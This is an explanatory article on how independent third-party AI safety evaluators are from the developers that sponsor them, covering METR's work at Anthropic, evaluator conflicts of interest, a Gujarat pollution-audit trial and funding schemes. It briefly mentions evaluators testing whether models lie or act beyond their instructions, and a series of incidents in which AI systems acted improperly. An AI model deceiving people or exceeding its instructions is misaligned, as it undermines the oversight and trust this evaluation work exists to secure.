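# Independence of third-party AI safety evaluators from their sponsors, and how disputes over their findings are resolved

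## What do third-party AI safety evaluators do, and what does independence mean for them?

A third-party AI safety evaluator is an outside organisation that examines an AI model or its developer's practices and reports on the risks. Evaluators test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon, whether it lies or acts beyond its instructions, and whether the developer's safeguards work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

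Developers hold most of the information an outsider would need to judge their models, and they keep much of it confidential, sometimes with good reason. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that other industries handle this problem with independent auditors, who read private records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. In AI, however, the company being evaluated normally picks the evaluator and controls what it sees. Some governments also run evaluations, but in most of the field, safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says this of the whole field, which is a slight overstatement.

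The term "third-party" is used loosely. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) places evaluations on a spectrum: first-party evaluations are done in-house, second-party evaluations under contract with the developer, and third-party evaluations without a contract. By that scheme, many of the best-known "third-party" evaluators are second parties. Common usage covers both groups, which makes it easy to forget that an evaluator with an agreement depends on the company for something, if only for access.

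### One evaluation from commission to release

SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, tested OpenAI's Astra model before its public release in 2026. OpenAI was the sponsor, the body that commissions an evaluation, pays for it or grants access for it. The evaluator's findings go to an oversight unit, which advises on them and may be a company's safety group, a committee of its board or a government office. A decision-maker then chooses whether to train, use or release the model.

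Different parties can fill these roles. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits, a regulator, the organisation under examination or another party can commission an engagement. When an AI developer commissions a test of its own model and its staff receive the results, the developer fills every role except the evaluator's.

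The scope of an evaluation, set after it is commissioned, covers which risks the evaluator will examine, by what methods and for how long. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut down its assessment to fit and then received four business days, NPR reported. Access covers which version of the model the evaluator may use, with which tools, and whether the evaluator may also read internal documents or talk to staff.

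Evaluators typically give the model questions or staged scenarios and analyse its responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's work with outside laboratories as open-ended, with each team using its own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. That claim is the finding, which is the evaluator's conclusion from the evidence and is separate from any decision about what to do in response.

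The evaluator writes up its findings, and the sponsor may comment on the draft. A company can spot errors that an outsider would miss, such as a misread log or a wrong model version. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while barring them from influencing the conclusions. The sponsor may also ask the evaluator to redact specified information before publication. Some evaluators then publish in full on their own websites. Otherwise the public may see only a mention in the developer's "system card", the document that accompanies a new model, and that mention may include little detail about how the evaluator reached its results.

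The final step is the developer's release decision, which follows a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) described it to NPR. A test that ends a few days before launch leaves little time to fix problems and retest, even if the evaluator's report is candid.

### Four kinds of work

Testing before release is the most familiar kind of third-party evaluation. It addresses the narrow question of what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, by a deadline the developer sets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the companies' view of its value in the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). It says outside assessments can confirm a company's own results, make the methods more robust and supplement the company's expertise. All of these benefits serve the developer's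 internal risk assessment, and the independence the Forum mentions is "methodological", which an evaluator can have in full without any right to disclose its findings.

A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose. A reviewer checks whether the evidence supports that argument, and may not run any tests. For example, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, read a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but questioned its assessment of the early-warning threshold, which METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed.

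In an incident investigation, the evaluator works out what a system did, why the safeguards failed and whether the company's account is accurate. The evaluator depends on logs and witnesses that the company controls, and the company has more to lose from the findings than from a routine test.

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which they could not learn by testing a finished model. Anthropic reserves the name "embedded evaluators" for a separate programme, but METR's working arrangement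 was much the same.

### What "overruling" an evaluator can mean

People who complain that a company overruled its evaluator may have any of these acts in mind:

- Altering a finding: the company gets the evaluator to write "low risk" where the draft had "moderate risk".
- Preventing publication: the company holds the evaluator to a confidentiality agreement, so that nobody outside learns the result.
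- Deciding against a finding: the company releases the model on schedule although the evaluator advised more testing.

Overruling an evaluator's finding and altering it call for different responses. A decision-maker who goes ahead against advice may be acting within its authority, and may even be right, since the evaluator judged one risk and the decision-maker has to weigh several. The finding stays on record, and others can later compare it with what happened. Altering a finding for any reason other than to correct a factual error destroys that record, and everyone who then reads the report, including the decision-maker, relies on a conclusion the evaluator did not reach.

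Limits on publication are harder to judge, because some secrets deserve protection. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and that "we redacted a lot". Both statements can be true, since on this account Anthropic altered no findings but withheld from the public much of what readers would need to check them.

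### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish two kinds of auditor independence. An auditor is independent in fact if they base their conclusion on the evidence and their own judgement, free of outside pressure. They are independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all the circumstances would have no reason to doubt this.

Independence in fact is largely a state of mind, so outsiders have to infer it. A finding that the sponsor dislikes is some evidence of it, such as METR's suggestion that Anthropic might have passed its own warning threshold. But a single unwelcome sentence does not rule out that the evaluator softened others. Ties and incentives are easier to observe, so most rules deal with independence in appearance.

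METR has been fairly open about its ties to AI companies. NPR reported that METR disclosed an incentive to keep relations with these companies "cordial", because it works with their nonpublic models and uses AI products for free. It worked out of a research centre that also hosted AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with those staff. METR added that it otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, and that it decides its own research methods. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluation partner. Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. Neither firm addressed the potential conflict in its press release.

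In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman traces recurring names and donors among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' association. He argues that industry and charities linked to effective altruism are deeply entangled with these members. One METR board member, for instance, was formerly a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator. Such ties can make evaluators appear less independent, but a shared donor or adviser does not show that anyone distorted a result. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

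The appearance of independence matters more when readers cannot check the evaluator's work. Anthropic's redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal, according to Infobae's summary of the report in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the evidence had been public, a reader worried about METR's friendships could have ignored them and examined the data.

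### What the field says independence requires

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a public letter that lists five conditions. Its more than 100 signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations.

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. AI companies must not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings.
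2. Companies bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and allow them to share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of employees.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak promptly and without a filter to the company's board, and can publish findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process. Redaction may protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
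4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including hostile lawsuits, and funding that will continue if they reach unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' and other outsiders' data.

The conditions are stricter than some current practice. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, while the signatories would allow redaction only to protect the interests they name. Accenture's other work for Anthropic would breach the first condition if it counts as "significant". The letter still lets developers choose and pay their evaluators, provided the payment does not depend on the result. The conditions protect evaluators' findings and the reporting of them to the board and the public, but give evaluators no say over whether a model is released.

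The Forum also publishes AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which turns part of this into a checklist that evaluators complete for each project. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. One clause bars the system's provider from exercising "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Another has the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest, and a checklist question covers staff who also work for the provider or a direct competitor.

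In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the word "simultaneously" leaves a large gap. The question about simultaneous employment misses an evaluator who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In his most telling example, METR disclosed for the Anthropic assessment that one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but still answered "No" to the question, which was correct as worded. He also notes that the control clause applies only to the provider, so a rival developer could control an evaluator without breaching it.

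These defects in the checklist are real, but they don't make the standard meaningless. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broad enough to cover a pending job offer, and METR did disclose the talks, which is how a critic could cite them. Adding a look-back period and a question about job offers would easily fix the checklist. Bak-Coleman also raises a harder problem that no form can remove, which is that evaluators hope to be invited to do the next evaluation.

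The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* measure how much an auditor has to take on trust from the company. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

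A high assurance level does not make an auditor independent. A firm could see every file at a developer and still worry about losing its next contract, while an academic with no ties to the developer might only be able to test the public product. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat independence as a separate principle. They want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing.

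### From informal pilots to embedded teams

The modern practice began around the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR started as a team. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), and it never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that ARC would need both kinds of access to judge the model's risky capabilities reliably.

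Some observers called this work an audit, but METR later said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, and gave three reasons it fell short of an audit. A non-disclosure agreement covered everything, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would inform deployment decisions. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

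In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, was promoting independent audits through his new institute, AVERI (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). In September, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators with employee-level access. At the end of that month, leading developers promised in a White House document to work with an external auditor or evaluator. By mid-October, METR had a six-person team with employee-level access at Anthropic. One security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* thought six people were far too few to audit a frontier laboratory.

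On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access varies with what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that this access fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. The evaluators had gained the right to publish conclusions under their own names, which METR lacked in 2023, but developers still chose which evaluators to invite.

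## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

An evaluator that hopes for another contract from a company has a reason to go easy on it. Studies of pollution audits and credit ratings suggest that this incentive changes what evaluators report, sometimes slightly and sometimes drastically. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of AI evaluators, so the evidence on AI comes from a few arrangements that have become public since late 2024.

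### How an evaluator comes to depend on a developer

A fixed fee paid in advance does little harm on its own, because the evaluator keeps the money whatever it reports. Repeat business is more of a problem. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who rely on steady demand from AI companies may produce favourable assessments to stay on good terms with them. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that loses one of them as a client loses a large part of its market.

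*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes several other ties between evaluators and AI companies. People who leave an AI company to become evaluators may still own shares in it, because they usually cannot sell them for some time. Evaluators may also hope for a job at the company later. Or an evaluator may sell the company other services, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did with Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and it ignored signs of fraud.

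Some of these ties affect the evaluator as an organisation, and others affect only individual staff. METR takes no fees from Anthropic, for example, but a rule that covered only its income would not cover the staff member who was discussing a job there. An evaluator that takes no money still needs the developer's permission to access the model.

### When softening a finding pays

A simple model shows how these ties could change a report. Suppose an evaluator has drafted a finding that the developer will dislike, and is considering a milder version. Let V be the profit the evaluator expects from future work for the developer, and r the extra chance of losing that work if it reports the finding as drafted. Let q be the chance that someone later discovers the softening, and H what discovery would cost the evaluator in penalties, clients and reputation. An evaluator that cared only about money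 would soften the finding if

r × V > q × H

The figures in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Situation | Expected loss from candour (r × V) | Expected loss from softening (q × H) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer is a repeat client | 30% × $3 million = $900,000 | 5% × $10 million = $500,000 | Soften |
| The same, but someone rechecks part of the work | 30% × $3 million = $900,000 | 20% × $10 million = $2 million | Report candidly |
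| An outside body assigns future work | 2% × $3 million = $60,000 | 5% × $10 million = $500,000 | Report candidly |
| The developer also brings the evaluator $40 million of other profit, and someone rechecks | 30% × $43 million = $12.9 million | 20% × $10 million = $2 million | Soften |

In the last row, the other contracts outweigh the effect of rechecking. A large firm with a lot of other business usually has more reputation to lose, so $10 million may be too low for H. But in this example, H would have to exceed $64.5 million before candour became cheaper.

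For AI evaluations, the chance of discovery may be very low. If an evaluator reports that an AI model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and none happens, nobody learns whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in twenty. The inequality also leaves out honesty. It measures how strong the temptation is, but it can't predict what a particular evaluator will do, because many would report candidly in all four situations.

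### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when these incentives change comes from factories in western India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year field experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants in the state with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

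This system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it would cost to take the readings properly, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

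To check the audit reports, the researchers sent technical teams to measure the same pollutants at the same places shortly afterwards. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than very low readings would. The gap was especially wide for particulate matter. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, when the true share was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

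The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system that differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
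- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Their reported readings for biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, were about 27 milligrams per litre higher, against a legal limit of 30. In response, the plants reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed because these plants had been so far above it.

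Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. It also suggests that the higher fees didn't work just by giving firms more money, because a firm could have spent the extra money on all its audits.

The trial's main limitation is that it tested the four changes together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each one separately, so they can't say which change produced the results. Two comparisons suggest that pay for accuracy and rechecks each helped. Reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors also reported more accurately for plants in the old system if one of their clients had recently been rechecked. But neither comparison was randomised, and the researchers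 think the changes depend on each other. Random rechecks do little if auditors can still win clients by being lenient, and a central pool does little if plants can still choose their auditors. Without rechecks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor.

Gujarat is therefore not evidence that paying AI evaluators from a central fund would work if developers still chose them. Paying evaluators for accuracy, as Gujarat did, would also be hard to copy. A technician can repeat a pollution reading ten days later with the same instruments, but no instrument measures whether a model might help automate AI research. Rechecks are more practical, since a second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, or read the same transcripts and compare conclusions.

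### What happened to credit ratings

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had switched four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

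When Moody's charged issuers and S&P did not, Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. General changes in the bond market can't explain this, because they would have affected both agencies. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which is where a conflict of interest would show up. The average rise was small, about a fifth of one rating category, but it saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

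Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, interprets the same rise in ratings differently. An issuer with a contract may share more private information with the agency, so a higher rating could be better informed. He found that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely in predicting defaults, relative to investor-paid ones, and that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits.

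Both explanations could be partly right, since an agency can learn more about an issuer and still lean in its favour. Duflo and colleagues cite a later comparison by Strobl and Xia, which found a wider gap between the ratings of an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Bias explains that pattern better than superior information does, although big clients may also share more information.

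Bonsall's findings are a good reason to keep evaluators close to developers, but a weaker reason to let developers pay them. In AI, an evaluator can have access without being paid by the developer, as METR does when it reads Anthropic's internal documents. It's less clear that a developer would be as open with an evaluator it had not picked.

Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants who rated companies on behalf of paying investors were swayed by what those investors stood to gain. The effect was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably scrutinise the rating.

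*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that regulators' reliance on credit ratings has probably distorted them more than who pays for them has. If a bank has to hold less capital against highly rated bonds, it may want a high rating more than an accurate one. Similarly, if an AI safety certificate brought legal protection, a developer might want the certificate more than an accurate evaluation.

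### Bias that the evaluator does not notice

Some psychologists think softening is usually not a deliberate choice, as the inequality above assumes it is. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman argued that auditors go through a gradual "moral seduction". They make small accommodations to a client that each seem reasonable at the time, and come to see the accounts as the client does while sincerely believing that they are objective. The theory builds on earlier psychological research, and the paper did not measure how often this happens in real audits.

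If they are right, punishment will work less well than the model suggests, because people who don't realise they are shading a finding won't worry about getting caught. Removing the tie altogether would be more effective. The Gujarat results are some evidence against this view, since auditors there changed their reports as soon as their incentives changed, which suggests they knew what they were doing. But someone who writes down a reading they never took almost certainly knows it. An evaluator who has to decide whether a risk is "low" or "moderate" has much more room for self-deception, so moral seduction is probably a bigger danger in AI than it was in Gujarat.

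A common remedy is to disclose the conflict and let readers allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar they saw only from a distance, with help from advisers who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more when the participant's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers disclosed this conflict of interest to only some of the participants.

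Participants who knew about the conflict of interest made less accurate guesses than those who didn't. They discounted the advice, but by too little, because the advisers inflated their suggestions more when they knew that participants had been warned. The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the expected discount, or because they felt the warning made it acceptable.

The experiment was a game with coins between strangers, whereas evaluators publish reports under their own names and have professional reputations, which the advisers lacked. It is therefore a poor argument for keeping conflicts secret. But it does give reason to doubt that disclosure alone will fix them, because a reader who learns that an evaluator has friends at Anthropic can't tell how much to discount its conclusions.

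### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A recent case shows what can go wrong when an evaluator doesn't disclose its funding. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch did not reveal that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until after this announcement.

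OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, except a set that Epoch was holding back for verification. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on this material. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to be open with contributors.

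Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch made them easier. But OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and seen most of the answers, and outsiders had only a private promise to rely on. If Epoch had disclosed this in November, mathematicians who objected could have declined to contribute, and readers could have waited for results on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Disclosure makes such choices possible even if people are bad at correcting for bias.

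### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic said that it would fund Accenture's embedded evaluation directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the area over five years.

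The bigger problem is Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic described the partnership's first product as an offering for chief information officers that puts Claude Code, its programming tool, at the centre of their companies' software development. Accenture therefore earns money when businesses trust Claude enough to buy it. A damning evaluation could cost it those sales as well as the evaluation contract, as in the last row of the table.

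Accenture can reasonably argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees, as a small nonprofit might. It reported about $70 billion in revenue for its 2025 financial year, so it can survive the loss of almost any client, and Faculty, the subsidiary that leads the work, already tests models for other leading AI developers. But Arthur Andersen was also a large firm with a reputation to protect. The people who manage a client relationship often have more at stake than their firm does, because it affects their bonuses and promotions. Accenture could reduce the pressure by ensuring that Faculty's evaluators don't report to anyone who sells Claude or share a bonus scheme with them.

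### METR and philanthropy

METR, by contrast, refuses payment from AI companies. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, Tom's Guide reported, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Because its funding comes from elsewhere, METR wouldn't lose income if a developer never invited it back, but it would lose access to the models it exists to study. METR's team at Anthropic also relied on the company for equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

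Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covers the writer Kevin Bass's allegation that METR is supported by foundations partly funded by the Anthropic shares of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Protos did not check whether the allegation was true.

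Moskovitz's reply deals with personal enrichment, but a foundation that owns shares in Anthropic still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. This conflict is real but remote. It would affect a finding only if the foundation cared more about its endowment than about the safety work it funds, and METR's staff knew this and acted on it. A developer that pays its evaluator directly can apply pressure much more easily.

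METR could also reduce the conflict by publishing the size of each donor's contribution, limiting the share that comes from anyone with a large stake in an AI company, and asking for multi-year grants with no conditions on findings. These steps would not affect the social ties METR has disclosed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the rules for accountants.

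There may also be too little philanthropic funding. Koivula and Tlaie considered it too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. METR's $71 million suggests that a famous evaluator can attract substantial funding, but less famous ones can't count on similar support.

### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that each leading company would pay between $10 million and $50 million, in the same range as what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

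The main objection is that the evaluators would still depend on the industry for money. No company could reward its own evaluator, but the companies might all prefer a lenient one, and they could cut their contributions if the fund kept choosing strict ones. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, should provide the initial funding. The central pool in Gujarat is not a precedent for industry funding, because the researchers raised the money and the plants paid nothing into it.

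The fund's rules can fix much of this. Companies could commit to a formula for several years and have no vote on who gets hired. Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate between companies after a set period, which would make it harder for an evaluator and a developer to grow close. But Gujarat had a three-year limit and its auditors still misreported, since a reputation for leniency could win them work at the next plant. Rotation only helps if someone other than the company chooses the replacement.

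The law could also give companies a reason to want strict evaluators. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making AI companies share the cost of each other's catastrophic failures. A developer that might have to pay for a rival's disaster would want someone competent to inspect that rival, and would be less interested in a fund that was lenient with everyone.

### Insurers who bear the loss

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that governments require AI developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would have to pay if a model caused harm, so it would lose money by trusting a flattering evaluation. LawAI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every fire that doesn't spread. An insurer that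 covered several AI developers would have a similar reason to pay for safety research and good evaluations.

Many insurers currently prefer not to cover AI at all. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wave of policies that exclude AI and says that insurers lack the data on loss frequency and severity they need to set prices. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents. For catastrophic losses that would hit many policies at once, it wants Congress to prepare a government backstop like the one the Price-Anderson Act provides for nuclear accidents.

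The database partly answers the objection, because insurers could learn to price common harms such as data breaches and would then have good reason to hire demanding evaluators. For the catastrophic risks that most concern METR and the other evaluators, however, the backstop would remove most of that incentive. If the government will cover losses above a certain amount, an insurer has little reason to investigate how likely those losses are. Even without a backstop, an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has limited reason to investigate losses larger than that.

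Developers could insure each other instead, as many of the largest American law firms do through mutual companies. The risk would then fall on people who understand the technology, which is an advantage over an ordinary insurer, but there would be no more money to pay for a catastrophe.

### Licensed private verifiers

Several American lawmakers prefer a different approach, in which the government licenses private organisations to check whether AI systems meet safety standards. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls them independent verification organisations (IVOs). The government would set the desired outcomes, IVOs would compete to verify them, and companies that opted in would gain a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Fathom, which campaigns for the idea, says the advantage is that separate bodies would build the system, test it and set the standard.

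The idea has spread quickly. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five IVOs, and a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed ones. Fathom also backed a California bill, SB 813, meant to protect developers from liability lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation.

LawAI objects that under these schemes developers would typically choose and pay their own verifier. Verifiers would then have a financial reason to be lenient, and competition between them could strengthen it. Supporters can reply that a government could revoke a verifier's licence for shoddy work. Competition might also reward quality if customers and courts learned which verifiers to trust.

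The Gujarat trial is evidence against this reply. Under the old system there, certified private auditors competed for clients, and the regulator could decertify them. Competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use, so its staff gave them little more than a formal review, and auditors had little reason to fear losing their certificates. AI verifiers might behave better, since they would have fewer clients and more press attention. But a licence gives the government power over verifiers only if its staff check their work, and a legal benefit for certified companies would give everyone involved more to gain or lose.

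### Assignment by a public body

Having a public body assign the evaluator would come closest to what worked in Gujarat. The body would keep a list of qualified evaluators, choose one for each evaluation, set a fee that covered the work, and have someone else recheck a sample of the results. The developer could still pay through a levy, as long as it couldn't choose the evaluator or withhold the money.

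Governments may not be good at assigning evaluators. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that too much involvement by public bodies can make evaluation less efficient, and that agencies tend to avoid risks and build new expertise slowly. An official who doesn't understand AI might assign a team that doesn't either. There may also be too few evaluators for assignment to be very random. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms to draw from, but perhaps only two or three organisations can judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

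A public body that chose the evaluator would not have to run tests itself, though. In Gujarat, private firms did the audits and engineering colleges did the rechecks. Recognising a competent evaluator takes much less expertise than doing the evaluation, and the body could hire advisers or rely on an accreditation scheme. Thurnherr and colleagues also cite a review of nine auditing systems in other industries, in which governments tended to be more involved where the risks were high and the information sensitive. Both are true of frontier AI. Even if the body had only two evaluators to choose from, a developer couldn't shop for the more lenient one, provided it didn't know in advance which it would get.

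The proposal to have an independent body choose and pay evaluators has the most evidence behind it, although that evidence comes from a single trial in another field. Developers could try most of it without waiting for a law. A nonprofit they don't control could pick an evaluator for each major release, pay a flat fee in advance, and hire a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests. Anthropic already says it wants pooled or government funding in the long run. Giving up its choice of evaluator would cost the company little money, but it would have to give real access to evaluators it might not have chosen.

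## Can a sponsor shape the result through scope, access and staff?

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can report only on what the developer lets it examine, so the developer can influence the evaluation without editing the report. An honest evaluator may miss a problem if the developer sets a narrow question, allows only a few days to answer it, supplies a version of the model that rarely misbehaves, or chooses which employees the evaluator meets.

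These limits can hide a danger whether or not there are good reasons for them. Many do have good reasons, since every evaluation needs a scope and developers have some secrets worth protecting.

### Models, information and time

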